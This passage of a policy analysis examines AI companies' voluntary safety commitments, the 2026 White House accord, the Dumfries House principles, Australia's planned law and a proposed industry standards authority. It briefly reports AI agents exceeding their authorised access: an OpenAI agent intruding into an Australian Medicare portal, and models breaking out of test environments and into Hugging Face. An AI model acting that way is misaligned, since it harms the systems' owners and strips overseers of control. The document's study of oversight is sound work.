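Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items that used the White House's own words. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name the team and show that it had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks.

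The researchers counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the commitments' vague wording.

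The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Results for particular promises varied even more.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies earned the point |
| Label AI-generated images and sound | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% on average, and eight companies scored zero |
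| Share non-public information with government | 2 companies |
| Test for every kind of risk the White House named | 2 companies |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 company |
| Help citizens understand AI | No company |

The labelling result overstates what the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce images or sound and could earn the points without doing anything. The eight that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

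Companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report this average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored highest, with two out of three possible points each.

Companies did well on promises that required little sacrifice. Describing what a model can do also advertises it, whereas an insider-threat programme costs money and annoys staff. The chemical industry similarly did better on accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than on pollution.

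The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the head start probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum divides the companies in almost the same way. Its six members all signed in July 2023, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent. The six members were large or well-funded developers that already published long technical reports and would probably have scored well anyway, so the scores don't show that joining the Forum or signing early changed any company's conduct.

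### What the scores leave out

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept most of its promises and still scored badly. Companies have the strongest case for secrecy on security, because a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. But some companies published enough to earn most of the security points, which suggests that the others could safely disclose more.

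The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review used a different method, asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. The two methods gave broadly similar results, though both depend on what companies choose to reveal.

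Neither method shows what the companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define exactly what counts as success, fit each company's business and let the public check the results. For instance, a company could publish a report after six months on what it changed.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Companies sometimes withdraw a promise openly. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

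The change fits the earlier model. Much of the cost of pausing is business lost to rivals that carry on, so pausing costs a company more in a close race than when it has a large lead. The new version removed the promise in the cases where keeping it would cost the most.

Anthropic received bad press for the change but paid no fine and needed no one's permission. It was still a member of the Frontier Model Forum in May, and in September the White House accepted its signature on a new safety accord. It may have lost some employees' or customers' trust, but outsiders can't easily measure that. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised in Seoul, but the Seoul commitments include no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them.

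Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy publicly. A company that quietly ignored its promise might have avoided the criticism. If critics punish only open withdrawals, companies will learn to make vaguer promises, which are easier to reinterpret.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

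Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. The accord therefore lacks two members of the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft and Amazon, but includes xAI and Nvidia, which are not members.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

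1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
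4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from competition law, so the companies still need legal advice on what they can agree to.

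The four layers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but no public agency approves the rules and no law makes breaking them an offence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal duty or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

The wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies compares the accord with the agreements that the committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The former official notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, and that they use "will" only for their promise to meet. This criticism is slightly harsh, because the accord also describes each company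 as "committed to doing this". But it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to make its controls "robust".

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* adds that some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. For those companies, complying will take little extra work and may not change much. The main improvement on the 2023 commitments is the external auditor of a company's safety controls, because nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the earlier promises.

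### Dates for the auditor and the board

On 3 December 2026, officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. SpaceX participated because xAI had become part of the company. The White House announced dates after the meeting (CNA, 2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
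| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the company will find it hard to answer vaguely. But the board review is only an aim, and the White House announced no penalty for missing any of the dates.

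The order of the deadlines may also cause trouble, because the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the standards they would apply. An auditor hired early could usefully help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

### Who chooses the auditor, sees the report and can stop a release

The company chooses and pays its auditor, and needs no government approval for its choice. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm auditing controls it had helped to design. A company could also agree with its auditor on a narrow scope that leaves out the most serious risks, then announce a favourable result. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

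Desai proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and independent checks on their work. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from such rules. But financial auditing had similar problems. After the accounting scandals around Enron, Congress barred auditors from designing the financial systems of the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. Some state legislatures have begun to consider who may check AI companies.

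The board committee sees the auditor's report, but the accord doesn't require the company to show it to the government, the other signatories or the public. INPO's reports are secret too, but the industry's insurer sees them and other chief executives see the grades. An AI company with a bad report would face no such pressure from an insurer or other chief executives unless the report leaked.

Neither the auditor nor the government can stop a release under the accord. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious one. A company can give its committee more power. OpenAI, for instance, announced in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release. At Meta, however, a director who blocked an important model could lose their seat, because Zuckerberg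 controls most of the votes.

Suppose that an auditor has a 70 per cent chance of finding a serious fault and an 80 per cent chance of reporting it without softening it, and that the committee has a 50 per cent chance of delaying the release in response. The chance that the fault delays the release is then 28 per cent. This would rise to 40 per cent if the auditor found every fault, or to 56 per cent if the committee always acted on the report. On these figures, the committee's willingness to act matters more than the auditor's skill at finding faults.

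### What could still make the accord costly to break

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming a committee of about ten people to oversee it. A company that broke it might lose goodwill at the White House, which matters to companies that want government contracts or permits for data centres. But this penalty depends on Trump's opinion of each company, so he could forgive one he liked.

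Consumer law could provide a more regular penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force, which is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. A company that announced an independent audit and never had one might be in legal trouble, but one that commissioned a poor audit would be much safer because the accord sets no standard for audit quality.

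The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. National Law Review considers this perhaps the most interesting sentence in the accord, since Congress could start from the layers and add rules for auditors. But the threat of legislation pushes companies to comply only if they believe it. Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, so the companies have little reason to expect a strict law soon if the accord fails.

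### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House set its dates, King Charles III launched ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. He had brought executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then arranged confidential discussions to develop the text, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped write the principles.

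The principles are so broad that few companies would object to them, and a company could claim to follow them without changing a release date. They describe AI as an essential engine of progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. They call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design, for people to remain responsible for the gravest decisions, and for society to share the benefits and burdens fairly.

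One more specific passage proposes international agreement on absolute limits for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help, and attacks on critical systems. The principles also call for those who build dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held accountable, but create no body to do this.

Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the principles but none has signed them, and that the principles include no enforcement and no duty to report. Royal sources presented the companies' help with the drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support. The Ditchley Foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

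That is a weaker commitment than the accord, which at least has signatures and dates. The king cannot legislate on AI, but he can bring rival companies together. Microsoft and Amazon took part although neither had signed the accord. The meetings may be more useful if governments build on them. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

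Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, welcoming the principles because they look "beyond regulation" to human values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed them, but Infobae reports his view that recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on deciding alone what happens. He also complained that governments offer tax breaks and data centres to companies that warn of existential risks from their own products.

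### The Medicare incident and Australia's plan to legislate

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got into an Australian government health website. The systems it reached included a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and disclosed it in September. The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

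The incident was a fair test of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI had signed the 2023 commitments, which included sharing information about risks with governments. It also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members warn one another but not a foreign health department. OpenAI eventually disclosed the intrusion, which a less open company might not have done. But the Australian government could not look for damage or warn other agencies until OpenAI was ready to tell it.

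A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened the part of the delay between August and September, but not the part from June to August, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Better monitoring of agents, the first layer of the White House accord, would help with the earlier part of the delay if companies do it properly.

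On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- keep up security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt when the government updates its standards.

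A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, and companies that broke them would face "significant penalties". The duties overlap heavily with what companies had already promised in Washington and Seoul, but a company could no longer escape them by revising its own policy and would have to stop operating in Australia instead.

How much that would cost depends on the company. Australia is a small part of the world market, so a developer that disliked the rules could threaten to leave. The threat would be more believable if the rules required expensive changes to a model the company sells everywhere than if they mainly required reports.

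The plan is still only an announcement. Piper Alderman notes that the government hasn't defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or said how quickly companies must report. The government also hasn't decided how large the penalties will be or whether they could fall on individual directors. Experience in American stockbroking suggests that this last question matters, because regulators there bar individuals much more readily than they close firms.

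On the same day, the government released and accepted 18 recommendations from an official review of the Medicare incident. They include considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents involving agents and of other cases in which AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend. They also include considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct.

Heavy penalties could discourage companies from admitting incidents that nobody else has noticed. The review therefore recommended exploring limits on how officials can use what a company reports about incidents, near misses and security flaws. In October, a parliamentary committee had also advised expanding such protections, but the government's announcement of its planned law did not mention them. An AI law could follow American aviation's reporting programmes by protecting prompt, complete reports while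 punishing companies that withheld what they knew.

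## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body to set safety standards for the most capable AI models, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, but unlike FINRA it would not answer to a federal agency. All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which writes guidance but has announced no penalty for members that ignore it.

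### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the authority in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, was probably only a few years away. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, since the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

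The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* describes how the scheme would work:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it. Weaker models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily hands over the model up to 30 days before release.
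3. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any serious flaws.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

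The body would update its tests every quarter at first. It would eventually write tests that developers had never seen, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

The fifth step would change the scheme most, because a developer that withheld a model from review would then be shut out of the American market, which would seriously hurt almost any AI company. Before that step, the developer would lose little except goodwill. Hassabis wrote that the step "could quickly follow", but only the government could take it.

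Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the dangers grew, an idea that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opened with. A slowdown would be much less effective if foreign developers ignored it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that access to American customers was the only reason he gave for foreign companies to submit to the tests, and that China had called for a global AI organisation open to every country. A Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not care much about formal access to the American market.

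### How the federal plan stalled

Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists the leaders of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, among the proposal's supporters. Two days after the essay appeared, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei broadly agreed on a framework. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could restrict access to the most dangerous ones. Worries about hacking had twice pushed officials into improvised regulation that summer, and they privately admitted that leaving the industry alone was untenable.

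OpenAI had earlier favoured a more conventional arrangement. Its June blueprint asked Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator like FINRA.

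The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke out against new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

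That instruction gave the companies a reason to meet but carried no threat of legislation. These three had asked for federal oversight and failed to get it, and the companies most opposed to oversight had even less to fear. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord a few days later, but it created no regulator.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (The Information) reports that the three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the talks and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

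### What the authority would do

Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the main points but could not verify them independently. On 李's account, the authority would have four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
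- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors.

The third and fourth tasks would fill gaps, because the 2023 commitments are vaguely worded and the White House accord sets no qualifications for auditors. But the three companies hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, about when the accord's first auditors are due to start. Those auditors will therefore probably begin work before anyone can certify them.

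The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the authority to add to its testing, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving out Meta would make agreement easier, but it would also let a large competitor skip tests that members had to pay for. Members of a voluntary network are most tempted to cheat when this happens.

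The largest gap in the proposal is sanctions. Nobody has set out what the authority could do to a company that failed a test, hid an incident or left. FINRA can bar a person from the industry because federal law requires brokers to belong to FINRA. Without such a law, the authority could at most publish a bad result or expel the company. Expulsion might hurt the company if large customers or insurers insisted on membership, but none has promised to.

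The list of possible leaders suggests that the companies want people with standing in Washington. For chief executive or chair, they considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR and would bring experience of testing models from outside. Paul Christiano was another, though his seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation would raise a question about his independence. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

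Bill Gates said the same month that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticised companies and policymakers for sometimes responding to worries about risk by setting up another organisation. The Forum's history gives this criticism some support, because its promised advisory board never became part of its published structure. In early December 2026 the launch window was still open, and the authority is best regarded as a plan until one of the three companies announces that it exists.

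### A version with legal force

Thomas (2026) had proposed a much stronger body in April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an article on the legal website Lawfare. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, argues that developers neglect safety because each fears falling behind, and that companies have the knowledge to write good rules but also a strong motive to break them. Thomas therefore wants Congress to require every large developer to join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, and to create a new federal agency to supervise it.

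The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as this organisation. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Engineers on loan from the companies would help write the detailed rules. Minor changes, such as a new benchmark, would take effect at once, but the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval, within months.

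Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results. If the results are poor, the developer must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can go to court.

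| | The companies' plan | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | None | A new agency with the final say on rules and penalties |
| Membership | Undecided | Compulsory above thresholds such as computing power, revenue or research spending |
| Board | Undecided | One seat per member, plus independent directors |
| Tests before release | Support for outside tests, perhaps some of its own | Compulsory tests and possibly a minimum testing period |
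| Incident reports | Common reporting rules | Not among the suggested rules |
| Auditors | Sets their qualifications | Outside auditors, or audits by the body itself |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | Yes |
| Penalties | None announced | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating |
| Protection from competition law | None beyond existing law | Granted by statute |

Thomas's version is better on almost every feature that affects whether a company obeys. A developer could not give up its membership and keep operating, or undercut its American rivals by skipping tests. The agency's final say would also help the body survive the kind of constitutional challenge that brokers have brought against FINRA.

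The weakest part of the proposal is the choice of the Forum. It is tiny beside FINRA, which has a budget of $1.3 billion, and its board is mostly policy staff. A law could give the Forum money and powers, but it would have to become an almost entirely different organisation. Thomas also doesn't say how many independent directors there should be. If perhaps a dozen members each held a seat and there were only four independents, the board could easily block a rule that most members disliked.

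Thomas admits that a small membership concentrates power, and recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. A dozen companies are much easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 brokers, but an agency may find it harder to ban one of twelve companies that supply the whole economy with AI than one broker among thousands.

He thinks the plan is politically realistic because both sides would gain from it. Developers would get uniform rules and a part in writing them, and safety advocates would get penalties for violations. But even a draft executive order failed to win enough support that summer, which counts against his optimism.

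### Which agreements competition law allows

Rivals that agree on safety rules may break American competition law, which bans price-fixing outright but weighs the benefits of most other agreements against their harm to competition. The table applies these principles to agreements that AI companies might make. Its ratings are judgements, because the relevant cases come from other industries.

| Agreement | Risk | Main reason |
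|---|---|---|
| Jointly asking Congress for stricter rules | Very low | The law protects petitions to government |
| Sharing jailbreaks and details of attacks | Low | Each company still decides what to sell |
| Writing a common test that companies may use as they like | Low | It helps buyers to compare products |
| Setting qualifications for auditors | Low to moderate | Unfair criteria could shut out a competitor |
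| Promising not to release a model until it passes a test | Considerable | It restricts what members sell |
| Pausing training together or capping capabilities | High | It makes every member's product worse or later |
| Refusing to supply developers that don't join | High | It resembles a boycott |

A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with a rival to do so is legally risky, even if waiting would be wiser for both.

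A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that a defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that competition is harmful in its own industry. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument as the engineers. They could answer that safety tests give customers useful information, whereas the engineers' ban withheld it. This would help to defend the tests more than the delay.

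The size of the possible damages also affects whether a developer would agree to a joint delay. Suppose a developer would lose $25 million of business to faster rivals by delaying a model alone, but would avoid that loss if they all delayed together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that customers win a lawsuit over $100 million of harm, and the court triples the damages, the agreement has an expected cost of $30 million. The company's lawyers would advise against it. If the law limited damages to the actual harm, the expected cost would fall to $10 million and the agreement would make sense.

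The existing statutes give only partial protection. The limit on damages in the 1984 research act would not apply to a joint delay, and the later protection for standards bodies depends on open and balanced procedures. The planned authority therefore has a practical reason to let smaller developers take part, because a rulebook that three dominant companies wrote in private would be much harder to defend as balanced.

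Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a proposed agreement. A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit unlikely but doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because it lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence purposes and gives those companies a defence in court for what they do under the agreement. But officials would have to supervise the cooperation closely, which the authority's current design avoids.

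The industry's need for a new exemption therefore depends on what companies want to agree on. They can reasonably say that the law already allows common tests and incident reports, but they have good reason to ask for a waiver if they want to slow down together.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an agreement of the riskier kind. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* reports that he wants developers to commit to limits on capability until researchers can better understand and monitor their models. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies would have to measure it on the same text for a fair comparison. Later training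 can also make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, which may be why Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well. In competition law, a promise not to go below an agreed perplexity looks very much like a promise not to improve a product.

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could protect deals on prices, chip purchases or hiring that have nothing to do with safety. But a narrower exemption might not be harmful. Congress could limit it to delays that follow a failed safety test, set an end date, have an official attend the companies' meetings and require the companies to publish their agreements. If companies rejected these limits, that would support the charge that safety was a pretext.

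### Amodei's call for a legal speed limit

A law requiring every company to wait avoids this difficulty, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei moved towards this solution during the autumn. His first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown. Huang called such warnings irresponsible, and Trump dismissed the dangers as hoaxes.

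The second part, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. The principle that attracted the most attention concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model work on its successors, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

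The gap between 14 days and 90 illustrates how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Suppose two developers are level, but one waits 75 days with each generation and the other waits 14. If the wait delays the next model by the same amount, the more careful company falls 61 days behind per generation, or about four months after two generations. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could lose its place among them. It would actually fall behind by less, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

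A law would put American companies on equal terms with each other but would not slow developers abroad. Amodei puts the American companies' lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. With two generations of models a year, a 90-day wait for each could use up as much as six months of that lead.

The waiting period would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the standards authority might miss because tests before release don't apply to them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not after a customer gained access. But while a regulator can see a public release, it would need access to a company's records or staff to find out when a model finished training and what the model had worked on since. The outside evaluators in Amodei's first essay could supply some of that information.

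Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies called for tighter rules that day and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. Their calls are more believable because the companies give something up by pausing, but the pauses also give them a reason to want the same delay imposed on everyone else.

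The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei assumes careful management and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable. If that assumption is wrong, a company that races to set a good example may do more harm by speeding up the race than good by improving its rivals' habits. Amodei and thezvi disagree about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, and a 90-day wait would help much less if the hard problems take years to solve.

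Amodei describes his principles as a minimum and opposes a federal law that broadly overrides state rules. However, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Because Amodei's essay and the draft take different positions, legislators will have to judge the company by the legislative text it supports. Congress has passed neither Amodei's principles nor the draft. Tam's *United States* reports that several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none has become law.

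### Whether safety rules protect large companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the FINRA idea in August, before either essay appeared. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He said that the term "self-regulation" disguised a new government agency, that models would wait in line for approval while China caught up, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

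Sacks was largely right about the label. A body that needs a federal agency's approval for its rules is a form of co-regulation, and Thomas is open about this in the proposal. But the plan that emerged in September has no government supervisor, so it can't be a government agency in disguise. The lack of a supervisor makes capture more likely, because no public official could reject a rule that favoured the founders.

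Testing could create a queue of models awaiting review. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If a testing body could handle three models at a time and took 30 days for each, it would review about 36 a year. If developers submitted 48, the backlog after a year would be 12 models, or four months' work. The body could avoid this by hiring more staff or testing closely related models together, but somebody would have to pay for the extra capacity before the queue formed.

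Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay and added that the essay had no plan for controlling the regulator.

Thomas replies that compliance costs hardly matter when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. That is true for the largest companies, but a compliance cost of $50 million would add 2.5 per cent to a budget of $2 billion and 25 per cent to a budget of $200 million. The smaller company would face this cost only if the rules covered it. Thomas's suggested thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending would probably exempt it, while Hassabis's benchmarks would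 include it if it built a very capable model cheaply. Including it is better for safety, because a model built cheaply can be just as dangerous, but this places the heaviest relative burden on the most efficient newcomer. Free testing for small developers would remove much of that burden.

Standards can also exclude rivals even when they cost little to follow. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a private standards body might approve plastic conduit for use in buildings. They recruited 230 people to join the body and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. A plastics company sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The steel makers had said that plastic was a fire risk, and some may have believed it. A standards authority could shut out open models in the same way, by requiring safeguards that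 only a company running its model on its own servers can provide. Some of those safeguards may be necessary, so independent experts would have to judge each rule on the evidence.

Cohere has since signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that signatories agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. This fits Gomez's claim that he objects to who writes the rules, not to the testing. Hassabis had offered open-source developers a place on the board of his proposed body, but the three companies planning the authority have not yet announced who will vote on its standards.

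## Private verifiers under state law in the United States

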